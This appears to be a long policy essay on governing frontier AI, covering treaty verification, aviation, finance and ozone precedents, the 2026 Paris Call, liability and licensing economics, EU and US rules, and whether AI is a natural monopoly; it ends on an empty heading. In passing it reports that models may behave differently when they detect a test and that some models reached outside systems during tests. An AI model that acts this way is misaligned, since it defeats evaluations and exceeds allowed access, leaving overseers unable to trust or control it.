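Inspectors have to check that a country's declared data centres are doing what the country says they are, and that it has no undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues recommend collecting six largely independent kinds of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. With these, inspectors could repeat part of a declared training run to see whether the result matches, and check whether all the declared work accounts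 for the power the site used. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying.

A government could try to defeat these checks by tampering with chips before installation, feeding false data to inspectors or threatening whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think the technical methods could eventually work, but expect cheats to be able to get around them until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people keep it secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that verification is probably feasible for many agreements, even at short notice, given strong political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries.

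Even perfect verification would show only that a country had followed the rule. That helps little if the rule relies on tests that models can recognise, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

### Evidence from aviation, finance and the ozone layer

Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies in 2022 and found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance were the exception, and enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to make other treaties more effective. Trager and colleagues cite the review in support of trade restrictions. However, governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

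The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines but leaves penalties to other governments. Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had risen many thousandfold. The audits cannot explain most of this improvement, because aircraft had already become far safer by the time they began in the 1990s.

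The evidence is clearer that losing market access changes behaviour. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator found that Mexico did not meet ICAO standards and barred its airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico reformed its aviation law and regained its safety rating in September 2023. AI is a similarly international business, and one company's disaster could discredit the rest. But AI has no long record of accidents to base standards on, and it is harder to block than an airliner, which has to land where officials can ground it.

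The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, puts countries with weak controls against it on a "grey" list and the worst on a "black" list. It cannot fine anyone, but it calls for extra checks on blacklisted countries, and banks and investors become wary of countries on either list. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

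According to Trager and colleagues, compliance with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they caution that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. FATF has rated countries much lower on whether their laws work than on whether they have them. An AI organisation could likewise publish lists of countries that fall short, but it too would find that some countries adopt rules without making them work. It would have more trouble than FATF with enforcement, because international payments pass through banks, whereas a model can spread as a file that anyone can copy. Cloud companies could control access as banks do, but only for customers who need their machines.

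**Bank capital.** The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, sets minimum levels of bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Its standards have no legal force of their own. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard, and other countries feared the two would apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan, whose banks were expanding with little capital, joined a wider agreement the next year.

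The Basel Committee raised its standards after the 2008 financial crisis, and the average core capital ratio of large international banks rose from about 7% in 2011 to about 13% a decade later. A high ratio does not guarantee that a bank is safe, however. Credit Suisse reported 14.1% at the end of 2022 and still needed a rescue in March 2023. Countries also watch one another, and when the United States delayed the final part of the reforms, the EU and Britain postponed some of their own rules. AI resembles banking in that a few large firms in a few countries create most of the risk, but AI regulators have no common measure like the capital ratio.

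**The ozone layer.** The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging case. Every UN member has joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040. Members agreed not to trade in these chemicals with non-members. The economist Scott Barrett credits this threat with drawing countries in, much as in the ten-country example. A fund helped developing countries pay for the change. US chemical companies backed the agreement partly because they wanted foreign rivals to face the same limits.

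Measurements of the atmosphere could also reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising. Another team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

Like the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls, AI can harm people far from where companies make it, and a handful of firms control essential supplies. But chemical companies could sell substitutes, whereas no safer product offers a developer the same rewards as the most capable model. A secret training run also leaves no gas in the atmosphere for monitors to detect. In 1993, the Protocol's members decided that it was not feasible to ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, and a ban on goods made with uncertified AI would raise the same difficulty.

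### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

By the end of 2026, governments had agreed on nothing as strict for AI. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

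The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". Governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns.

The declaration sets no shared limits on risk and leaves safety standards to each country's authorities. It contains no trade restrictions or other penalties, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked enforcement power. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not. The declaration assigns nobody to check whether governments comply.

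Countries will need common tests and incident reports before they can enforce any rules. Trager and colleagues recommended starting with a small group of countries if a global agreement could not be reached. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that isolated pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements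 for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Negotiating within a year would be difficult but possible. In 1944, it took 52 governments about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. But they had a strong common interest in safe air travel, and the United States had called the conference. Guterres cannot compel any country to negotiate. Poorer countries may also want something in return for joining, as they did with agreements to protect the ozone layer. Participants in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which could give countries without an AI industry a reason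 to join.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

Sceptics argue that rivalry between the United States and China rules out binding rules. Each government may believe that a lead in AI will bring lasting military and economic power, and each would suspect the other of cheating. Inspections could expose the secrets that make a lead valuable. Trade restrictions would have less force against countries with such large home markets. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

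There is some historical support for the sceptics' view. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which did not provide for inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. US policy does not point towards a treaty either. The agreement that President Trump reached with AI executives in September 2026 focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

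Baker and colleagues reply that shared danger has led bitter rivals to cooperate before, as after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Less than a year later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections to tell these apart from earthquakes. A first agreement on AI might likewise cover only what each side can see for itself, such as very large data centres.

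The two countries also share some interests. Neither would gain if terrorists used AI to build a biological weapon, or if a system escaped human control. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no way to verify compliance. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers use its chips, it might replace broad export bans with narrower limits. American firms would then sell more chips, and China would get more for civilian use.

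An agreement depends largely on whether both governments come to see the danger as shared, and on whether reliable monitoring exists by then. If a near-disaster persuaded them, they would have little time to develop that monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends starting work early on secure monitoring devices and chip tracking. Governments could use many of the same tools to enforce their own laws, so the work would be useful even without a treaty.

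## Mandatory testing, licensing and liability

Even without a treaty, a government can make domestic AI developers bear more of the cost of the harm they cause. It can require tests or licences before a model is released. It can impose duties after release, such as reporting accidents, and fine companies that neglect them. It can also let victims sue, and require developers to carry insurance.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm to people who have no dealings with its developer, which is an expected harm of $100 million. Testing and repairs would cost $40 million and halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $50 million. A developer that never pays for such harm has no financial reason to do the work.

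### What regulators, courts and insurers need to know

A regulator that sets rules before release has to know which tests reveal danger, how much fixes help and what people lose by waiting. Approving a dangerous model may lead users to trust it more, while blocking a safe one denies people benefits they may never hear about. Officials get more blame for approving a product that causes a disaster than for delaying a useful one, which pushes them towards delay. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, the United States began to require proof that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, though later researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes.

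Duties after release require less foresight, because the regulator can learn from how people actually use a model, but it has to find out about breaches. If it catches one in four, the fine has to be four times the harm to deter companies as well as certain punishment would. But heavy fines for accidents that companies report themselves give them a reason to hide the next one. US aviation regulators generally don't penalise pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA-run programme. Any duty after release comes too late for some harms. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own machines, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

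Under liability, officials have even less to decide in advance. The developer, who usually knows most about the model, decides which precautions are worth their cost, and a court measures the harm only if it happens. Courts also make mistakes, and awards that are too low leave carelessness profitable, while excessive ones can drive useful products off the market. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that liability also works badly when the injurer cannot pay in full. If the developer in the example is worth $2 billion, it can lose no more than that, so testing reduces its expected liability by only $10 million and it won't spend the $40 million on testing. The largest developers could pay far more. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Even a company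 worth that much could not pay for the harm from a disaster that killed millions of people.

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to test. An insurer would need to charge about $100 million to cover the untested model and $50 million to cover the tested one, so testing would save the developer more than it costs. But an insurer that can't tell how much the tests reduce the risk will charge careful and careless developers the same.

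The US nuclear industry's insurance scheme is one way to cover rare disasters. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The law caps the industry's liability at the combined total, about $16 billion. Because each operator may have to pay for the others' accidents, it has a reason to care how they run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. An AI insurance pool could work similarly, but a similar cap would leave the public to bear any losses above it.

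New EU liability rules cover software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to show that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. The rules cover injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses. The European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

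### Safety spending in an AI supply chain

Most businesses that sell AI services adapt a model that another company trained, so governments have to decide which of the two to regulate. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market with one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm separately over the access fee. Each firm then decides how much safety work to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, through lost reputation or penalties, but cost the provider nothing directly.

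A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where *k* is the amount of safety training data the firm adds and *n* is the amount the provider used. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data helps a travel agency less than its own data does. The cost with perfect training is *a*, while *b* sets how much accidents add and β sets how quickly more data reduces them. The firm adds data until its total safety level reaches

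$$k + n^{\rho} = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

where λ is the price of data and *A* measures how much profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises. If the provider has already reached that level, the firm adds nothing.

Competition makes *A* larger, because a firm with higher costs also loses customers to its rivals. The industry as a whole keeps most of those sales, so firms spend more on safety than would maximise its total profit. With five firms, a β of 1 and products halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply about 50% more safety data than the amount that would maximise industry profit.

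Firms may still spend too little. If the benchmark also includes what customers gain from the products, five firms overspend only when their products are closer substitutes than in this example. That benchmark still leaves out harm from accidents that the firms never pay for. Adding competitors also reduces each firm's sales, which lowers the level of safety it chooses.

The provider gains from safety only through the fees it can charge. Suppose $10 million of safety work would raise its customers' combined gains by $15 million, and bargaining gives the provider half of any gain. It would collect $7.5 million, less than the work costs, so it does not do the work. The customers would be better off paying for all of it, but they negotiate one by one, after the provider has made its decision. The incentive grows with the number of customers, because one investment serves them all. A provider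 with enough customers may do so much safety work that they need to do none.

A legal minimum safety level raises safety and lowers profits only if it is higher than the level firms already choose. The table applies Tsoy's approach to a travel agency that would save $30 million a year by using AI, before counting accidents and its own safety work. Its accidents cost $100 million divided by its safety level. The provider supplies a safety level of 1, and each additional unit costs the agency $1 million.

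| Legal minimum | Level the agency chooses | Cost of accidents | Safety spending | Gain to split with the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or 5 | 10 | $10 million | $9 million | $11 million |
| 20 | 20 | $5 million | $19 million | $6 million |
| 40 | Stops using AI | – | – | – |

With a minimum of 20, the agency spends $10 million more to avoid $5 million in accident costs. The rule is worthwhile if it also prevents more than $5 million of harm to other people. With a minimum of 40, the agency would lose $11.5 million by using AI. If enough customers leave, or the provider's share of the gain no longer covers its costs, the provider leaves the market as well.

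A minimum safety standard for the provider alone can have less effect than expected. Each firm cuts its own safety work as the provider's increases, so total safety rises only once the provider exceeds the level the firms would have reached anyway. In Tsoy's analysis, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider has no effect because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. New liability increases safety spending if better training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it may mainly reduce profits, leaving less money for safety.

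Tsoy's analysis covers errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the rules perfectly. It therefore offers little guidance on how much testing a developer should do for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

### When weak rules backfire

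Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a less reassuring result about minimum standards. In their simplest case, a provider makes a model and one application developer improves it. Suppose the product earns 1 for each unit of safety, the two companies split the revenue equally, and each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Their formulas then give these results:

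| Rule | Provider adds | Developer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Developer's product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Provider must reach 0.50 and the product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer would add only 0.25 whatever the provider did, so a provider that did nothing would share the revenue from a poor product. A minimum of 0.40 guarantees a better product at the developer's expense. The provider therefore stops spending on safety, and the final product is less safe than it was before the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some minimum below the unregulated level has this effect for any revenue split that gives each company a share.

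Strict rules for both companies leave both better off. An informal agreement could not achieve this, because once the provider had added 0.50, the developer would do best to add 0.25 and let the provider's profit fall to 0.13. The law makes such an agreement credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

Tsoy finds no backfiring, largely because the analysis assumes that each unit of safety data costs the same, so a firm that gets less safety from its provider buys more to make up the difference. In the other analysis, each extra unit costs more than the last, so the firm makes up only part of the shortfall. Which assumption fits better depends on the hazard. A travel agency can probably train its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can't remove knowledge of dangerous viruses from a model it rents. For hazards like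 that, a government that regulates only applications risks making safety worse. Both results are theoretical, and nobody has measured how providers respond to rules on their customers.

### Voluntary promises

The US government has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test their models, protect them from theft and report on their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which joined only in July 2024, scored lowest with 13%. The average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and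 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it, and most of the commitments did not require publication. Some companies also hardly develop their own models, so they had few weights to protect. A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behavior, since it may already have been testing its models. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no way to monitor compliance.

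The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is more specific about monitoring. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up controls on what their models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee this work. The agreement followed a run of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached outside systems during tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

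The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. The task force had adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on board committees, which they "will aim" to convene by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

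Each company will also choose its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of this incentive in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Some plants hired and paid their own pollution auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The independent auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut pollution. The US government could copy this design by assigning auditors to the six companies, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent of a pollution reading to recheck.

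### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act has bound providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It places the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). These providers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

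The EU AI Act lets providers release a model without the European Commission's approval. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, but it can then put the model on sale. The Commission therefore has to find problems quickly enough to act on them. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This may limit what the Commission can do about accidents inside a developer's laboratory, even when a model under test breaks into someone else's computers.

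The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses, so it currently regulates model providers more heavily than most companies that apply the models. This at least avoids the reverse arrangement, which is the most likely to backfire. In a simulation by Laufer and colleagues with one provider and three application developers, rules for the provider alone made all three products slightly safer, but rules for both the provider and the developers improved the safety of the least safe product more.

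### De facto licensing in the United States

The US system is formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers of advanced models to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators access 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Trump put off signing that version after objections from the industry, according to a consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

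On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, an article in *Lawfare* called the result a de facto licensing system. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the pro-regulation policy group ARI, says the administration regularly prevents releases using unspecified criteria.

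The government and leading developers agreed on a more detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups urged Trump to release the framework. There is a case for keeping some tests secret, but not the criteria for a decision. A developer could train a model to pass a published test, and an attacker could learn from it which abilities to look for. But without the criteria, a developer can't tell what to fix, and outsiders can't check whether officials favour particular companies. Nor can anyone estimate how often the government blocks safe models or lets dangerous ones through.

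State laws are more open but milder. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to disclose how they manage serious risks. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the strictest state bills have failed, while those that match what companies already do have become law.

### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's leaked bill

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that disclosure is no longer enough and that governments should regulate frontier models the way they regulate aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test any model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. The testers could work for a public agency, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.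 Amodei says such a law would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew which tests would matter, but that models' skill at finding software flaws has since made the danger clear.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied the essay in June 2026, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Federal law would override state laws on these risks only if it were at least as strong as the framework. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, contrasts the policy with a proposal OpenAI published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block a release.

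Anthropic then took a bill to Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. According to The Next Web, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, with wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

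The word "imminent" could matter more than anything else in the bill. If a model raised the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the expected harm would be enormous, but a judge might not call the danger imminent. In defence of the bill, a court hearing protects companies from arbitrary decisions, and two of Anthropic's models had just been withdrawn without one. A law could meet both concerns by letting the regulator suspend a release for a few weeks on moderate evidence and requiring it to present stronger evidence to a court for a longer suspension.

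### Capture, barriers to entry and delay

Critics of licensing warn of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Aviation, Amodei's model for AI, is an example. The US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft better than the regulator's own staff did. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators would depend even more on companies for expertise, because AI companies pay far more than governments can.

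The industry's support for regulation is weaker evidence of capture than it may seem. In the analysis by Laufer and colleagues, companies gain from strict rules because they can trust one another to comply, and the public gains too. Providers also gain from weak rules that apply only to their customers, so lobbying for such rules deserves more suspicion. Milder state bills may have succeeded because of the industry's influence, or because legislators copied existing practices that they knew companies could follow. Governments can reduce the risk of capture by publishing their criteria, choosing the auditors and paying enough to hire experts. They could also keep liability in place for approved models, so that companies would still have a reason to be careful if the regulator were lenient.

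Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. A $20 million testing programme costs a company with $500 million in annual revenue 4% of that revenue, but a company with $50 billion only 0.04%. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt most small developers, but would also reduce safety. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and $900 million in research spending would be exempt however dangerous its model was. A threshold based on a model's tested abilities would cover a start-up with a dangerous model, but someone would have to pay for the first test. Public funding would help pay for small developers' tests.

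When leading models keep their position for only a few months, a 90-day review could use up much of that time, and even a 30-day review postpones the benefits for users. If every leading developer faces the same wait, none falls behind the others, which removes much of the pressure to skip tests. Foreign rivals may still gain if they can sell without a review. The wait can also improve security. A model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, and giving infrastructure operators access 30 days early lets them repair some of those flaws before anyone else can use the model to find them.

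## Utility-style rules and public provision of AI

Testing rules and liability deal with safety but do little to stop a dominant company from overcharging customers or refusing to serve its competitors. Governments faced these problems with railways, electricity and telephones, and some legal scholars want to use the same remedies for AI: duties to serve everyone on equal terms, price control, separation of business lines and publicly owned competitors.

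### Natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two or more could. If *C(Q)* is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, then dividing that quantity between two companies raises the total cost:

$$C(Q_1 + Q_2) < C(Q_1) + C(Q_2)$$

Natural monopolies usually arise when the fixed cost is very large and the cost per use is low. A second railway between two towns needs its own track, even if the first has room for every passenger. An AI model is likewise expensive to train, but using it to answer one more question costs little.

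Suppose a model costs $7 billion a year to develop, including a normal return for investors, and $2 per task to run. Nobody would use it at a price of $10, and each $1 off the price adds a billion tasks a year. The last column shows how much more customers would have been willing to pay than they did.

| Pricing | Price | Tasks per year | Revenue | Total cost | Profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
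| Monopoly price | $6 | 4 billion | $24 billion | $15 billion | $9 billion | $8 billion |
| Average cost | $3 | 7 billion | $21 billion | $21 billion | 0 | $24.5 billion |
| Marginal cost | $2 | 8 billion | $16 billion | $23 billion | −$7 billion | $32 billion |

Without regulation, the company charges $6. At $3, revenue just covers all its costs, and utility regulators usually aim for a price near this. At $2, everyone willing to pay the cost of a task can have it, but the company never recovers the $7 billion and would not develop the model without a subsidy. That subsidy would cost taxpayers $7 billion and give customers only $7.5 billion more than they gain at $3.

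Competition is an expensive solution in such a market. One company can perform seven billion tasks for $21 billion, but two companies with separate models would spend $28 billion for the same work. If they cut prices to $2 per task, both would lose everything they had spent on development. If they competed less fiercely, by choosing how much capacity to build, standard theory predicts a price of about $4.67 per task. Each would barely make a profit, and a third company would make a loss.

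The number of companies a market can support therefore depends on its size and on development costs. If demand in the example doubled, there would be room for three companies, but if development costs then doubled too, there would again be room for only two. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) write that the cost of frontier models has risen fast, which pushes the industry towards natural monopoly, but that the market is growing too, and it is unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster.

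### The case that AI models fit the description

Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, argued that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where development is very expensive and network effects are strong. A network effect makes a product more valuable as more people use it. In AI, users may supply data that improves the model, which then attracts more users. Narechania saw intrusive data collection and biased results partly as the poor service expected from a monopolist, and proposed regulating service as well as prices.

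Korinek and Vipra think user data matters less for AI models than for social media. But they also argue that customers tend to stay with the service they know, and that a developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster. This faster development could let the leader get further ahead of its competitors.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, dispute most of this. They argue that developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so user data is close to irrelevant. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) likewise calls fears about control of data overstated. Goldstein and Salib also point out that whether a fixed cost is large depends on the size of the market. By their figures, training GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion, while OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. This comparison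 understates the fixed costs, because a developer also has to pay for research and failed experiments.

The low cost per use is also less certain than it was. Reasoning models do more computation on each hard task, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that serving more users does not spread this cost. If each task in the example cost $5 instead of $2, a second company would raise the cost of seven billion tasks by a sixth instead of a third. But Epoch AI expects the cost of any given level of ability to fall quickly, so the higher cost may not last. Scarce capacity also protects rivals for now, because a leader that is short of chips cannot take over everyone else's customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply.

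### Market evidence from 2025 and 2026

The market for models has become more competitive since these arguments began. Korinek and Vipra note that GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model in September 2023, but 16 laboratories had surpassed its original version by November 2024. The OECD counted 47 developers in April 2026, though many of them are far from the frontier. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another in May 2026, which is half the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

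*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's share of the market for running language models fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% in early 2026, while the four largest companies' combined share fell from about 95% to 81%. A standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086. Four equal companies would score 2,500. The market is still above the US competition agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market, which they lowered to 1,800 in 2023, although Du calls it moderately concentrated.

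Prices have fallen fastest for cheaper models. Developers charge by the token, a short word or part of one, and Du estimates that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years. Flagship prices show almost no steady decline, but this is weak evidence of market power because Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model that becomes cheap drops out of the category. For example, GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, is more capable than OpenAI's o3 but falls outside the category because it cost $1.25, compared with $10 for o3. Better evidence is that the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market for reasoning models at $0.55 when OpenAI was charging $15. DeepSeek may have accepted low profits to win customers, but so large a gap is hard to explain by costs alone.

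Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a leading developer can charge high prices. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models vary with the test.

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capabilities, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capabilities, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK government's AI institute, cyber skills, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
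| Epoch AI, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects three of these figures, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the British one. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public ones, deliberately or not. Even a ten-month lag leaves little time to exploit a monopoly, but a leading developer that used AI to speed up its own research could lengthen the lag.

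As of late 2026, the evidence does not support treating language models as a natural monopoly. The case for intervention is stronger for chips and cloud computing, where the OECD found far higher concentration. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) cites this concentration as one reason not to rely on open models, because whoever builds or runs them still needs chips and usually rents them from a large cloud company.

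High market shares alone do not make chips or cloud computing natural monopolies. *Economic Foundations*, an essay on the theory, argues that if a company can recover its fixed costs when it leaves a market, the threat of new competitors restrains even a sole supplier. A cloud company can sell its chips or rent them out, but a developer cannot recover the money it spent training an outdated model. The threat also depends on customers being willing to switch, and Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched supplier each year. McNish (2026) thinks economists have defined natural monopoly so narrowly that no real industry qualifies, and proposes a five-part test for deciding what to regulate.

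### Rules from railways, power and telephones

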